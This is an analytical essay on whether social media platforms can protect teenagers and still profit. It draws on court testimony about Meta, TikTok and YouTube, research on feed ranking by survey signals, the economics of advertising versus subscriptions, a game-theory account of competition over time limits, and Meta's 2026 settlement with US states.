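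Low uptake is weak evidence that teenagers did not want the reminders, since Meta's own research had shown that its tools were hard to find. SBS reports that Francesco Fogu, Instagram's director of product design, conceded in court that Meta "knew adoption rates would be lower" if the tools were not on by default. Meta later reported that 97% of 13- to 15-year-olds keep their default restrictions, but this does not prove that they like them, because teenagers under 16 need a parent's consent to turn them off.

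Volichenko, who worked on Instagram's mental well-being team in 2022 and 2023, testified that the company considered making the reminder a default but refused because doing so would hurt its core metrics. He said managers feared having to explain a large fall to their own superiors. Under cross-examination, he agreed that even with low uptake, hundreds of thousands of teenagers used the reminder, and that it would miss those who opened the app often but briefly. Asked whether Meta's announcement had been a sham, he said it was accurate but the goal had not been ambitious enough.

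Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, gave the same jury a harsher assessment. He said Take a Break was "designed to fail" because most people never change their settings, Fortune reports. He also said that Meta consistently put profit ahead of safety and earned nothing from people who stepped away from its apps. Béjar left the company in 2015 and returned as a consultant from 2019 to 2021, so he had seen much of its safety work. But his consultancy ended before Take a Break launched, so his remark about its design is better read as expert criticism than as an eyewitness account of the decision.

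### TikTok's 60-minute prompt

TikTok's records show that in late 2022 its government relations staff wanted a new screen-time feature quickly, to relieve pressure from American and European politicians. The safety team proposed a hard cap on teenagers' use, according to the districts' brief. In 2023 TikTok launched a 60-minute limit that teenagers could bypass by entering a four-digit code.

In TikTok's own experiment, teenagers' average use fell from 108.5 minutes a day to about 107, or 1.4%. OPB's *States probed TikTok for years* (2024), Louisville Public Media (2024) and the Associated Press all report these figures, but they rely on the same complaint by Kentucky's attorney general. Reporters could read the relevant passages only because of a mistake in the redactions, Allyn (2024) reported on NPR. The figures therefore accurately reflect what Kentucky alleged, and very probably an internal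 TikTok document, but TikTok has not published the experiment or its margin of error. The districts' lawyers cite other TikTok documents that also show no negative effect on minors' average session length.

Kentucky alleges that TikTok never meant the screen-time prompt to reduce teenagers' use by much. Manila Bulletin (2024) reports that an executive, Zhu Wenjia, approved it only if its effect on "core metrics" was minimal. TikTok also planned to "revisit the design" if teenagers' use fell by more than 10%, or about 11 minutes a day. ABC News' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform* reports that the company's first measure of success was public trust gained through media coverage, and that its measures did not include reduced screen time.

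A hard cap of 60 minutes could not have met that condition, because it would have brought teenagers' average viewing time down to 60 minutes or less, a fall of at least 48.5 minutes, or 45%. According to one TikTok document in the districts' brief, the goal was "not to reduce time spent". In another, someone warned that even "a few minutes fewer means fewer ads" and, at TikTok's scale, a significant loss of revenue. No other document in these cases links a time limit to advertising so directly.

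TikTok replied in 2024 that Kentucky's complaint cherry-picked misleading quotations and took outdated documents out of context. TikTok's documents also describe a policy of "agency", under which users decide when to stop. That policy has some merit for older teenagers, and a hard cap could cut off a conversation or a video they are making. But in the company's focus groups, half of the teenagers wanted a tool that would stop them from ignoring a limit.

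ByteDance, TikTok's creator, had already built stricter limits into Douyin, the app's Chinese version. From 2021 Douyin limited verified users under 14 to 40 minutes a day and blocked them between 10pm and 6am. These limits prove that the technology existed, but they are poor evidence of what ByteDance would do voluntarily, because Chinese regulators were pressing companies to restrict children's use. The districts' lawyers nevertheless treat them as proof that ByteDance chose profit over safety in America. In 2025 TikTok began interrupting American teenagers under 16 after 10pm with a calming exercise, which they can dismiss.

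### YouTube's age estimates

YouTube switched autoplay on by default in 2015, expecting this to increase watch time, according to an internal document quoted in the districts' brief. Autoplay soon accounted for 16% of viewing on desktop computers, so YouTube made a real concession in 2021 when it turned autoplay off by default for users aged 13 to 17. But the change applied only to teenagers who signed in and gave their true age, and YouTube's staff knew that only a small fraction of minors did.

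YouTube could have protected more minors by estimating users' ages from their behaviour. It started doing so in the European Union in late 2020 and in Britain in 2021, after new laws required it to do more to protect minors. It used the estimates to turn off autoplay and turn on reminders to take breaks and go to bed. It did not start estimating American users' ages this way until 2025.

Neal Mohan, YouTube's chief executive, testified that the models were by then good enough and that the company was "willing to take that financial hit". He said YouTube had worried about mistaking adults for minors and showing those adults non-personalised advertisements. The company had forecast the cost, but the figures are blacked out in the public version of the brief. The districts' lawyers write that only a preference for revenue over safety can explain the delay.

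That goes too far, because misclassifying millions of adults would annoy them as well as cost money. But concerns about accuracy do not fully explain the delay either. YouTube already trusted the models enough to change Europeans' settings, and it could have done the same for Americans without changing the advertisements they saw. It acted first in Europe, where the law required it to, and waited more than four years to act in the United States, which had no such requirement.

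The Tech Oversight Project's summary of a smaller YouTube decision goes further than the document it quotes. In September 2021, a product manager wrote that the company had looked into helping people who watched late at night, but that this was not "as high a ROI" (return on investment) as other projects. The summary concludes that YouTube rejected the feature because protecting children's sleep was not profitable enough. But the quotation comes from a plan for the digital well-being team, so the manager may have meant that other well-being projects would help more people for the same effort.

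Cristos Goodrow, a YouTube executive, told the Los Angeles jury that the company wants people to find what they came for quickly and regards long scrolling as a failure. He also said that YouTube offered timers and break reminders because children should not lose sleep over the platform, Channels TV (2026) reports. However, a 2019 YouTube strategy paper described more frequent daily use as "not well aligned" with efforts to improve digital well-being.

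### Revenue, growth, caution or doubt

The wish to protect short-term advertising revenue fits TikTok's warning about fewer advertisements and Mohan's remark about a financial hit, but it fits the dispute over private accounts poorly. Zuckerberg testified that teenagers bring in less than 1% of Meta's advertising revenue. If so, losing 2.2% of them would have cost the company less than about $44 million in 2025, when it took in nearly $201 billion.

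At a lifetime value of $270 to $350 each, the 1.5 million monthly teenage users whom the growth team expected to lose every year would be worth $405 million to $525 million. This is a crude estimate, because the per-user values came from Facebook rather than Instagram, and some of the teenagers would have joined later anyway. But it shows why a growth team might resist losing users who earn the company little today. The growth staff wrote about daily and monthly users, not dollars, and may never have made such a calculation. Their job was growth, which the company expected to bring in money later.

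Organisational caution also mattered. The "one-way door" rule discouraged tests of any protection that would be embarrassing to withdraw, and Volichenko described managers who dreaded reporting a fall in use. After Project Daisy, staff complained that Meta's standard for well-being improvements was impossible to meet.

The companies' doubts about effectiveness were often reasonable, since outside researchers have not shown that most of these changes improve minors' health. Meta also doubted its own research. In a 2020 study, people who left Facebook for a week reported less depression and anxiety. According to Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried 'Causal' Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025), Meta stopped the work and declared internally that the "existing media narrative" about the company had tainted the results. Expectations can distort such a study. But a company can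 test a protection it is unsure about, and Instagram's staff could not test the break reminder as a default. Doubts about effectiveness also do not explain why TikTok decided in advance to reconsider its time limit if teenagers' use fell too much.

Several of the protections did eventually reach American teenagers by default, usually when the companies were under outside pressure.

| Protection | First proposed or used | Default for American teenagers | Outside pressure at the time |
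|---|---|---|---|
| Private accounts on Instagram | 2019 | 2021 for new users under 16, 2024 for existing teenage users | British children's design code in 2021, states' lawsuit by 2024 |
| Hidden like counts on Instagram | 2019 | Required from 2026 | Court order and settlement |
| Break reminder on Instagram | 2021 | 2024 | States' lawsuit |
| Age estimates on YouTube | 2020, in the EU | 2025 | Lawsuits by families and school districts |

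TikTok's prompt fits the same pattern. The districts' brief quotes an instruction to release the new tools by 23 March 2023, because the chief executive, Shou Chew, was due to testify to Congress that day. The timing alone doesn't prove that pressure caused each launch, since the technology also improved and the companies learned from earlier versions. But in 2020 Meta's well-being staff had recommended private accounts for teenagers, and the main recorded objection was the growth team's forecast. By late 2024, when dozens of states were suing it, Meta had accepted the predicted loss for all its teenage users.

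## Can a platform rank for something other than engagement and still profit?

In the disputes over private accounts and time limits, staff at Meta and TikTok treated a fall in use as a drawback, but the fall is sometimes temporary. Facebook once sent a group of users far fewer notifications than usual for a year. Their visits dropped at first, then recovered, and by the end they were using Facebook more than their use before the cut would have predicted, according to a post by five of Meta's data scientists quoted in *Analytics at Meta* (2023).

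A platform can also rank for something besides engagement, by adding terms to the score that orders the feed:

score = engagement terms + a × predicted survey answer + b × predicted return + c × quality rating

The predicted survey answer estimates how the user would rate the post. The predicted return estimates how likely the user is to come back over the following days or weeks. Each post has one quality rating for all viewers. The larger a, b and c are, the more engagement the platform is willing to give up today. Users can also make explicit choices, such as blocking a topic. A non-personalised feed uses no individual predictions.

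Much of the public evidence on these options comes from *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024). The paper combines published and leaked company documents with a day of discussion among 18 people, most of whom had worked on ranking at large platforms or studied it at universities.

### From a few survey answers to a prediction for everyone

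Few users answer surveys in a feed. Li, He and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* that Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, asks "Are you satisfied with this video?" on about 0.5% of video views, and that users click on fewer than 2% of those questions. That is less than one answer for every 10,000 views, so the platform has to predict users' satisfaction with the rest.

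Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) explains how the company predicts whether a video will match a user's interests. Each day, Meta picks viewing sessions at random and asks users to rate how well a video matches their interests on a scale from 1 to 5. It weights the answers to correct for the kinds of people who tend to respond, then converts each one to a yes or no. Engineers train a small model to predict that answer from information about the user and the video, along with the main ranking system's predictions. The small model might learn, for example, that people often give low ratings to videos they are likely to finish but unlikely to share. Because Meta already calculates those predictions for every candidate video, it can estimate an answer for users who have never seen the survey.

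The estimates are rough. Users agreed with 48.3% of the good matches identified by Meta's earlier rules of thumb and 63.2% of those identified by its new model. One company told Cunningham and colleagues that its survey predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with the real answers, so they explained only about 4% of the variation. A weak prediction can still improve a feed if the platform applies it to every video it ranks.

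*Retentive Relevance*, by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, describes how Meta's researchers used a similar prediction to change the ranking. They asked users of a large video feed how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like the one they had just seen, and collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries. If the predicted chance of a positive answer is above 0.76, the video gets a fixed boost. If it is below 0.38, the video loses points in proportion to the shortfall. Between those values, the score stays the same.

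Suppose the boost is 0.05 and the penalty is half the shortfall. A prank video with an engagement score of 0.90 and a predicted chance of 0.18 falls to 0.80. A cookery video that starts at 0.80 with a predicted chance of 0.80 rises to 0.85 and ranks above the prank video.

In a 14-day A/B test, the real version of this change reduced reports of bad content by 1.36% and taps on "not interested" by 2.6%. Sessions per user rose by 0.03%, with a margin of error almost as large. Meta's interest survey did better commercially. In a test on more than 10 million users, high ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. When Cunningham and colleagues wrote their review, they knew of no clear public evidence that ranking by survey answers helped retention. Meta has since published some evidence of this about its own products.

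The choice of question matters, however. Bakhshi and colleagues also asked whether the video was worth the user's time, but the answers did not help them predict who would come back the next day. Answers to the question about returning raised the accuracy of their predictions from 78% to 83%. A company that picks its survey question by how well it predicts retention will therefore prefer the one about returning. Yet a user who cannot stop watching could truthfully say that they are very likely to return. The company learns more from a survey than from watch time only if it asks about something other than future watching.

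### Explicit choices and Pinterest

Few people change a setting, which made Instagram's break reminder ineffective and is also a problem for asking users to adjust their own feeds. When Instagram hid like counts by default and let people bring them back, 35% left them hidden, compared with fewer than 1% when hiding them was optional, according to an internal document cited by Cunningham and colleagues. One platform increased use of its controls as much as tenfold by making them easier to find or prompting people to use them.

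A platform can also learn from the few users who tell it what they dislike. Facebook users gave negative reactions only about 0.5% as often as positive ones. The company still used signals such as taps on a post's X to predict which posts other people would dislike. Adding that prediction to the ranking raised the share of posts that users said were worth their time by 3.3% and cut viral inflammatory content by 8% to 10%.

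Pinterest, where people collect pictures and videos of things they want to make, buy or do, presents itself as proof that a platform can rank posts by better signals than views alone. Its *A more positive internet?* (2023) says the company gives priority to deliberate actions, especially saving a post for later, and that this brings how-to videos and self-care ideas to the top in place of conspiracy theories. Pinterest also asks users to rate images and trains a model to predict those ratings for other images, according to thenote.app's *Improving Quality of Recommended Content through Pinner Surveys*. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Bringing Better Feeds to Life* reports that Pinterest uses survey answers to check new ranking models before launch.

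Saving a post is still engagement, so Pinterest has changed which kinds of engagement it rewards. The change may simply be good business. Participants in Cunningham's workshop thought that actions that take effort or show intent, such as bookmarking, did more to keep users over the long term than passive ones. Someone who saves many pictures of kitchens is also an attractive customer for companies that sell them. Social Media Today reports that Pinterest adds variety to its recommendations partly because variety drives engagement.

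As evidence that users benefit, Pinterest cites a study it ran with the University of California, Berkeley, in which ten minutes a day of inspiring content helped protect young people against burnout and stress. The company says content from any site could have this effect. The study supports viewing inspiring content, but it did not test whether ranking by saves leaves Pinterest's users better off than ranking by views. Pinterest's account also includes no before-and-after figures for time spent or revenue.

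### Why a two-week test can reject a profitable change

Companies typically decide whether to launch a change using tests that run for one or two weeks. Cunningham and colleagues collected several cases in which the result later reversed, and one kind of change for which the loss seems to have grown over time. The table also includes the notification experiment.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
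|---|---|---|
| Facebook sent fewer notifications | Fewer visits | More use after a year |
| YouTube demoted "trashy" and tabloid-style videos | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time higher than in the comparison group after three months |
| Facebook removed some quality ratings from its ranking | Impressions up about 0.4% after a month | Less activity after two years |
| Facebook switched people to a mostly chronological feed | Time down 3% after ten days and still falling (2018 test) | Time down 20% on average over three months (2020 test) |

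Tactics such as clickbait can raise engagement at first but lower it later. A misleading headline gets a click today, but each disappointment makes the reader slightly less likely to return. People who get too many notifications may learn to ignore them or turn them off, and then the platform can't reach them with useful ones either.

Suppose a protective change cuts use by 1% on the first day, but use then rises by 0.05 percentage points every week because fewer people leave. Over a two-week test, use is down by an average of 0.95%. Use returns to its old level after 20 weeks. Over the first half-year it is still down by an average of 0.35%, so a team with a half-yearly target would count the change as a failure. Over the full year, use is up by an average of 0.3%.

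A longer test would reveal the gain, but the Knight-Georgetown Institute found that most companies rarely keep a comparison group for more than three months, even when they run thousands of short tests a year. Small platforms don't have enough users to set some aside for that long. Managers judged on engagement have little reason to defend a loss that might turn into a gain after their next review. A company can use predicted retention as an early indicator, but it still needs some year-long experiments to check whether the prediction is accurate.

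These cases probably make the long-run effects look better than they are. Companies tend to publicise changes that were good for both users and business, and researchers know about some of the others only through leaks. Nobody outside the companies knows how many protective changes lost money in the first fortnight and kept losing it. The experiments also covered users in general, and teenagers may respond differently.

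Notifications remain the most promising case because Meta has repeatedly found that it can send fewer of them. In 2022 Meta reported that many of Instagram's daily digests went to active users who would have seen the same stories without a reminder. Meta's *A New Ranking Framework for Better Notification Quality on Instagram* (2025) describes a system that sends fewer, more varied notifications and gets a higher engagement rate. That doesn't necessarily mean total engagement rose, since leaving out the least interesting notifications raises the average.

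### What happens without personalisation

In late 2020, researchers working with Meta moved a random sample of consenting adults on Facebook and Instagram to a non-personalised, chronological feed. Over the next three months, average time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. Twitter had kept some users on a chronological feed since 2016, and they saw about 38% fewer posts a day.

IDDP's *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023) reports that the chronological feed showed people less uncivil content on Facebook but more political and untrustworthy content on both Facebook and Instagram. Cunningham and colleagues add that the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. The platforms' normal ranking includes quality ratings as well as engagement, and the chronological feed removed much of the benefit of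 both.

A non-personalised feed for minors, which Meta's 2026 settlement with US states includes, could therefore reduce use, but separate rules about quality might still be needed. The 10% fall on Instagram may also be a poor guide to what a teenager would do now, because Instagram had only just launched Reels in 2020. A teenager who mostly watches videos by strangers would lose far more from a feed limited to accounts they follow than someone who came to see friends' photographs.

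A personalised feed can still predict what people want but favour different posts from the usual ranking. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five such feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X during and after the 2024 American election. A browser extension reordered, replaced or added posts for 9,386 adults over six months. One version promoted posts that showed curiosity or compassion and demoted insults and outrage, while another inserted news from reliable sources.

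Across the five versions, daily use fell by an average of 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 minutes on X. Changing a feed that already maximises time should reduce use, so the rise on X suggests that its own ranking was not maximising time. Hostility between supporters of the two parties fell slightly. Well-being did not change, and participants reported slightly worse experiences, mainly in the versions that added news or posts challenging political stereotypes. The extension worked only on desktop computers, where people do a small part of their scrolling, so a full redesign could have larger effects in either direction.

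A two-month experiment on Bluesky, a smaller rival to X, had a more encouraging result. Northwestern University (2026) reports that a feed drawing on a wider range of users, which limited the influence of a few extreme ones, showed people less toxic content. They also enjoyed the platform more after the election than people with an engagement-based feed did. Bluesky's users lean left, so other people may not respond the same way.

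### Coming back and feeling better

Jonathan Stray, who worked on both the 2024 review and the browser experiment, defends retention as a measure in Tech Policy Press' *Ranking Content on Signals Other Than User Engagement*. He argues that people who return to a product for months or years are probably getting something out of it. This argument supports retention better than watch time, because an annoying feed can hold someone for an evening more easily than for a year. It is weaker for people who keep trying and failing to cut down. Facebook's notification experiment ended with more use, which would count as a success for the company even if some of the extra time came from people who already wanted to use it less.

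Measurements of well-being rarely show whether a ranking change is good for users. Cunningham and colleagues found that most changes to ranking shift broad measures of well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months, which is too little for most experiments to detect. Hiding like counts on Instagram reduced reports of negative social comparison by 2% but had no measurable effect on general well-being. At the workshop, one platform advised choosing narrower goals, because it had found that it could reduce unwanted contact between strangers and teenagers but that making people happier in general was much harder. A company that requires every protection to improve overall well-being before launch will therefore reject almost all of them, including some that prevent specific harms.

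### Would subscriptions remove the incentive?

An advertising-funded feed earns money from every extra minute a user spends on it, whether or not the user wanted to spend that time. Critics of advertising often propose subscriptions instead, because a subscriber pays the same fee for ten hours a month as for a hundred. Economists including Daron Acemoglu and his colleagues have linked advertising incentives to the spread of harmful content.

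In *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) try to explain why advertising has survived anyway. They treat advertisements as a price that users pay in attention. In their model, an advertising platform chooses how many advertisements to show each person, while a subscription platform shows none and earns a fee from each subscriber. Which platform makes more money depends on whether people object more to advertisements or to paying.

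Researchers had 1,810 American Facebook users install a browser extension. For one group, it hid enough advertisements to cut the ad load by 82%, but time on Facebook rose by only 6%. When the researchers simulated different business models, advertising earned at least as much as subscriptions and left users better off, because many would rather see advertisements than pay. When simulated users could choose between the two, about 17% took the paid version.

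That result holds the quality of the content constant, as Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues acknowledge. It therefore explains why companies prefer advertising but doesn't address Acemoglu's concern about how advertising affects the content. An optional subscription would also leave most people on the advertising-funded feed, and probably an even larger share of teenagers, because they have less money.

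The experiment also suggests that a platform could recover some of the revenue it loses to protective changes by showing more advertisements. If users barely notice the extra advertisements, a platform that loses 10% of its viewing time could restore its number of impressions by raising the ad load by about 12%, even allowing for the few people who would leave. Revenue would not recover fully, since advertisers would probably pay less for the extra slots, but it could fall by less than viewing time.

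Other models favour subscriptions because they make different assumptions about advertising. In *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines*, Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) compare advertising with subscriptions for AI services that answer questions. They assume that repeated advertising drives users away and that good answers without it turn some users into subscribers. In their simulations, heavy advertising earns more at first but leaves the company with fewer users later. Facebook's users did not behave this way during the 19-week browser experiment. Chatbot users may tolerate less advertising than Facebook users because they can take the same question to a rival without leaving their friends behind.

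Evidence from Netflix suggests that a subscription company still has reason to care about engagement. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2026), researchers from Netflix and two universities fitted a model to the viewing of two million American subscribers and checked it against a randomised experiment. They estimated that engagement would fall by 12% if Netflix recommended the same popular titles to everyone, and by 4% if it returned to the type of personalisation it used ten years earlier. They call these changes economically large because engagement and varied viewing are associated with subscribers' satisfaction and willingness to keep paying.

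Netflix also uses autoplay, which lengthens viewing. It introduced autoplay while it was still a pure subscription business, years before it added a cheaper plan with advertising in 2022. Subscriptions therefore do not remove the incentive to raise engagement.

Subscriptions probably change whose engagement matters most. Netflix benefits from getting someone who watches two hours a month to watch five, because that person might otherwise cancel. It would earn almost nothing from another three hours by someone who already watches 60, since that person is unlikely to cancel anyway. An advertising-funded feed can sell impressions in all of those extra hours. A subscription company therefore has much less to lose from a time limit for its heaviest users, who are the most likely to want to cut down. It may even gain from one if a parent pays the bill.

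### Which protections can pay for themselves

For a change that shortens use on an advertising-funded feed, the break-even point is easy to calculate. If each user spends less time and the platform earns the same from every minute, it needs this many more users to make up the loss:

required growth in users = cut in time / (1 − cut in time)

A change that cuts time per user by 1% pays for itself if the platform has about 1% more users than it would have had without the change. The reversals at Facebook and YouTube suggest this is achievable. A 10% cut would require 11% more users. The six-second wait in the Danish experiment cut teenagers' use by 38%, so a platform that adopted it would need 61% more teenage users to break even.

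A platform can therefore send fewer notifications, demote clickbait and rank partly by survey answers and still profit, because these changes remove things that irritate people and may keep them coming back. Stopping strangers from messaging teenagers might also be compatible with profit. Instagram's growth team expected to lose teenage users if it made their accounts private, but the loss could be smaller if the change also kept some teenagers from leaving after a frightening message.

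If hard time limits, night-time curfews and non-personalised feeds work as intended, they will almost certainly reduce what an advertising-funded platform earns from teenagers. The company could recover the money later if those teenagers were more likely to stay on the platform as adults, but no published experiment has followed teenagers for long enough to find out.

The costly group also includes the measures aimed most directly at lost sleep and unwanted time on the platform, the harms with the best evidence. Better ranking cannot replace these measures, because a teenager may rate every video five out of five at one in the morning and still be too tired for school.

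## Why does no platform want to restrict teenagers first?

When one platform limits teenagers' time, its rivals can gain some of that time. Most teenagers already use several services, which economists call multi-homing, so they can switch easily. A boy who reaches his limit on Instagram probably has TikTok on the same phone, with a feed based on months of his own viewing, so he does not need to find a new app or rebuild his list of friends. Instagram loses advertising revenue when he switches, and TikTok may gain some.

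### How teenagers divide their time

In a study published in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in November 2026, Lauren Hale of Stony Brook University and colleagues applied the rules in Meta's August settlement with US states to past records of app use from a large American study of child development. *TikTok, YouTube, Snapchat need to sign on to teen-use deal by Meta* (Spangler, 2026) reports that Meta's apps accounted for only 19.7% of the teenagers' use of five major platforms. A two-hour daily limit on Facebook and Instagram combined would have affected 7.7% of the teenagers, while the same limit across all five platforms would have affected 63.1%.

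The gap is so wide because few teenagers spend two hours a day on any one company's apps. A girl who spends 50 minutes on Instagram, 60 on TikTok, 50 on YouTube and 40 on Snapchat uses social media for more than three hours a day without reaching a two-hour limit on any of them.

These figures show how teenagers divide their time, but not whether they spend it elsewhere when an app restricts them. An antitrust case provides some evidence on that. In 2020 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition and consumer protection agency, sued Meta for monopolising "personal social networking", a market that it said excluded TikTok and YouTube. The judge, James Boasberg, examined what people did when they lost access to an app, including during the YouTube outage in 2018, the Meta outage in 2021, India's ban on TikTok and TikTok's brief shutdown in the United States. He also considered an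 experiment that paid people to change their app use. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), decided in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, he concluded that personal social networking apps were no longer clearly separate from apps like TikTok and YouTube, and that Meta had no monopoly.

An outage is more disruptive than a time limit, though, because it removes a whole service, including messages, for everyone at once. A daily limit removes only the later minutes, when a teenager may be more willing to stop. The outages also affected users of all ages, so we cannot tell from them how many of the minutes a 14-year-old lost to a limit would go to another feed.

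### How the feeds became alike

TikTok arrived in the United States in 2018 with a feed that chose videos based on viewers' interests rather than who their friends were. By early 2025, more than 170 million Americans used it each month. Meta added Reels to Instagram in 2020 and to Facebook in 2021, and Boasberg found that Meta had copied TikTok to keep people on its own apps. A TikTok document in the case described Reels as an attempt to win back young adults' time. YouTube added Shorts, and TikTok told Australian regulators that the three formats were "virtually — and deliberately — indistinguishable".

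The copying made it easier for users to switch platforms. Friends' posts keep people on a network because they cannot see those posts elsewhere, but by January 2025 Americans spent only 17% of their Facebook time and 7% of their Instagram time on content from friends. Most of the rest went to videos by strangers, and many creators post the same videos on every platform. TikTok added messages and tools for finding friends, and Instagram's Adam Mosseri testified that the two apps had "met in the middle".

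A platform that restricted teenagers could try to keep them by making their remaining time on it better, perhaps by showing them fewer advertisements. Meta's estimates suggest this would achieve little. In a 2021 email thread cited in the opinion, the company predicted that cutting teenagers' ad load by 80% would make them use Facebook only 3% more often.

Protective changes have spread more slowly than Reels did. Meta introduced Reels to compete with TikTok's feed within about two years of TikTok's American launch, but took five years to make private accounts the default for all teenagers on Instagram.

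### A game between two platforms

Rivalry can block a change that two companies would both accept if they made it together. In a simple game with invented numbers, two similar platforms each earn 100 when neither limits teenagers' time. If one adopts a limit alone, it earns 70 and its rival earns 120. If both adopt it, each earns 90.

A platform without a limit also faces an expected cost, L, from lawsuits, fines and bad publicity. L is the size of the cost multiplied by its probability, so a 10% chance of losing 200 counts as 20. Each cell in the table gives platform A's earnings first.

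| | B has no limit | B adopts the limit |
|---|---|---|
| A has no limit | 100 − L, 100 − L | 120 − L, 70 |
| A adopts the limit | 70, 120 − L | 90, 90 |

If B has no limit, adopting one takes A from 100 − L to 70. If B has a limit, adopting one takes A from 120 − L to 90. In both cases A gives up 30 and avoids L, so it acts alone only when L is above 30. When both platforms adopt the limit, each gives up only 10.

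When L is below 10, therefore, neither platform wants limits, even joint ones. Between 10 and 30, both would prefer joint limits, but neither adopts a limit. If L is 20, for example, each earns 80 without limits and would earn 90 if both had them. But if one kept its limit, the other could drop its own and earn 100. Above 30, each platform adopts a limit whatever its rival does.

The gap between 10 and 30 comes entirely from displacement, the movement of time to a rival. If a platform that acts alone loses D, and a share s of that loss becomes its rival's gain, the two thresholds are:

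L needed to act alone = D

L needed to prefer joint limits = D × (1 − s)

Here D is 30, and two-thirds of it goes to the rival. If none of it did, both thresholds would be 30, and the companies could no longer blame competition for their inaction.

Real companies also compete year after year. Suppose L stays at 20, both platforms have limits, and each will abandon its limit for good if the other does. A platform that cheats gains 10 in the first year, then loses 10 in every later year. Cheating therefore loses money overall if the company values a dollar earned next year at more than half a dollar earned this year, as most companies do. Rivals could keep limits in place without a written contract, provided they could see each other cheat. Outsiders can easily check a default time limit, but lax age estimates are harder to detect. One platform would still have to go first, and a new competitor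 could arrive, as TikTok did to challenge Instagram, and set no limits.

The game also treats the two platforms as equals, but Snap depends far more on minors for its revenue than Meta does, so the threat that makes Meta act may not be enough to make Snap act. If parents rewarded the first platform to act, a platform acting alone would lose less than 30 and have less reason to wait for the other.

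### Students who would pay to log off together

Users can be caught in a similar trap. A teenager who quits an app alone misses what friends are doing there, but would miss less if everyone quit together. The economists Leonardo Bursztyn, Benjamin Handel and colleagues measured this in an experiment with more than 1,000 American college students, reported in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023).

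The researchers first asked students how much money they would need to deactivate their TikTok or Instagram account for four weeks while everyone else kept using the platform. They then asked about deactivating the accounts of all participating students at their university, including their own. Students could either ask to be paid for this or offer to pay for it. Real money was at stake, which gave them a reason to answer truthfully.

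| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment users needed to leave alone | $59 | $47 |
| Average amount users would pay for everyone to leave | $28 | $10 |
| Active users who would be better off if nobody had the app | 64% | 48% |

For the average TikTok user, leaving alone was $59 worse than staying, but leaving together with other students was $28 better. Whether the others also left therefore changed the value of leaving by $87. Students without accounts would have paid even more for the others to leave, $67 for TikTok and $39 for Instagram. A researcher who asked users only about leaving alone, or a company that looked only at how many stayed, would have concluded that TikTok greatly benefited its users.

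The participants were adults, and four weeks away from an app is different from a two-hour limit. Some may also have used the second question to express disapproval of social media, since a mass deactivation must have seemed unlikely. About half of the Instagram users did not want Instagram to disappear. Still, the results suggest that teenagers may resent a limit less when it applies to their friends too. They also weaken the defence that people who keep using an app must want it in its present form.

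### Why the companies cannot simply agree

A contract between the platforms would solve the problem in the game, but it might be illegal. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. If Meta, TikTok and YouTube agreed to cap teenagers' hours, they would jointly limit the supply of a service and its advertising space. Meta beat the FTC by showing that the three compete for the same people's time, which would make such a contract harder to defend.

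A good purpose does not always protect an agreement between competitors from antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that price competition would endanger public safety. In 1979 the Justice Department sued the American broadcasters' association over the limits on television advertising in its voluntary code. A judge ruled one of those limits illegal in 1982, and the association gave up the code. A court might be more willing to accept a limit that protects children, but the companies would have to risk a lawsuit to find out.

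Companies have more freedom to cooperate if each still decides its own rules. In February 2026, Meta, TikTok and Snap agreed to let independent evaluators grade their platforms on teenage safety, including how easily teenagers can take breaks from their feeds, according to Tubefilter's *Meta, TikTok, and Snap agree to be rated for teen safety* (2026). A bad grade might raise L a little, but a company can change nothing in response. Companies can also lobby together for a law, or make separate agreements with a government.

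### The adoption trigger in Meta's settlement

Meta took the last of these routes on 26 August 2026, when it settled with 47 states and several territories. Among other terms, the settlement gives teenagers a two-hour daily limit across Facebook and Instagram, which they can turn off only with a parent's permission, and blocks most use from midnight to 6am. Under an adoption trigger, Meta must tighten its daily limit, lengthen the night-time block and pay the states roughly $5 billion more if its main rivals accept similar rules and make comparable payments (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*).

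Accounts differ on which platforms have to join. Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) names only YouTube and TikTok. Both must introduce a one-hour daily limit, a night-time block and age assurance (estimating or verifying a user's age). Each must also match Meta's contingent sum of about $5.3 billion, half of which depends on YouTube's payment and half on TikTok's. Bansal and Hendrix also include Snap, as does OPB's *Why Meta's settlement could be an 'inflection point'* (2026). Since the rivals' limit would be one hour, Meta's own would presumably fall from two hours to one.

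The trigger gives the states a financial reason to pursue TikTok and YouTube, which raises L for both. Keller (2026), in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, calls the trigger "a bounty to impose specific rules on its competitors" and could find no precedent for it. AEI's *Unpacking Meta's massive settlement with state attorneys general* notes a similar criticism, that the deal amounts to "regulatory capture via litigation". California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, defended the wider aim at a press conference, calling the harm to teenagers an industry-wide problem.

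The matching payments have the opposite effect because they make joining more expensive, though they also stop a rival from getting the benefits of a common standard for less than Meta paid. In the game, a platform that had to pay 15 to join would earn 75 under joint limits, less than the 80 it earns without them when L is 20. For TikTok, $5.3 billion is not far below its projected American advertising revenue for 2022, though its sales have grown since.

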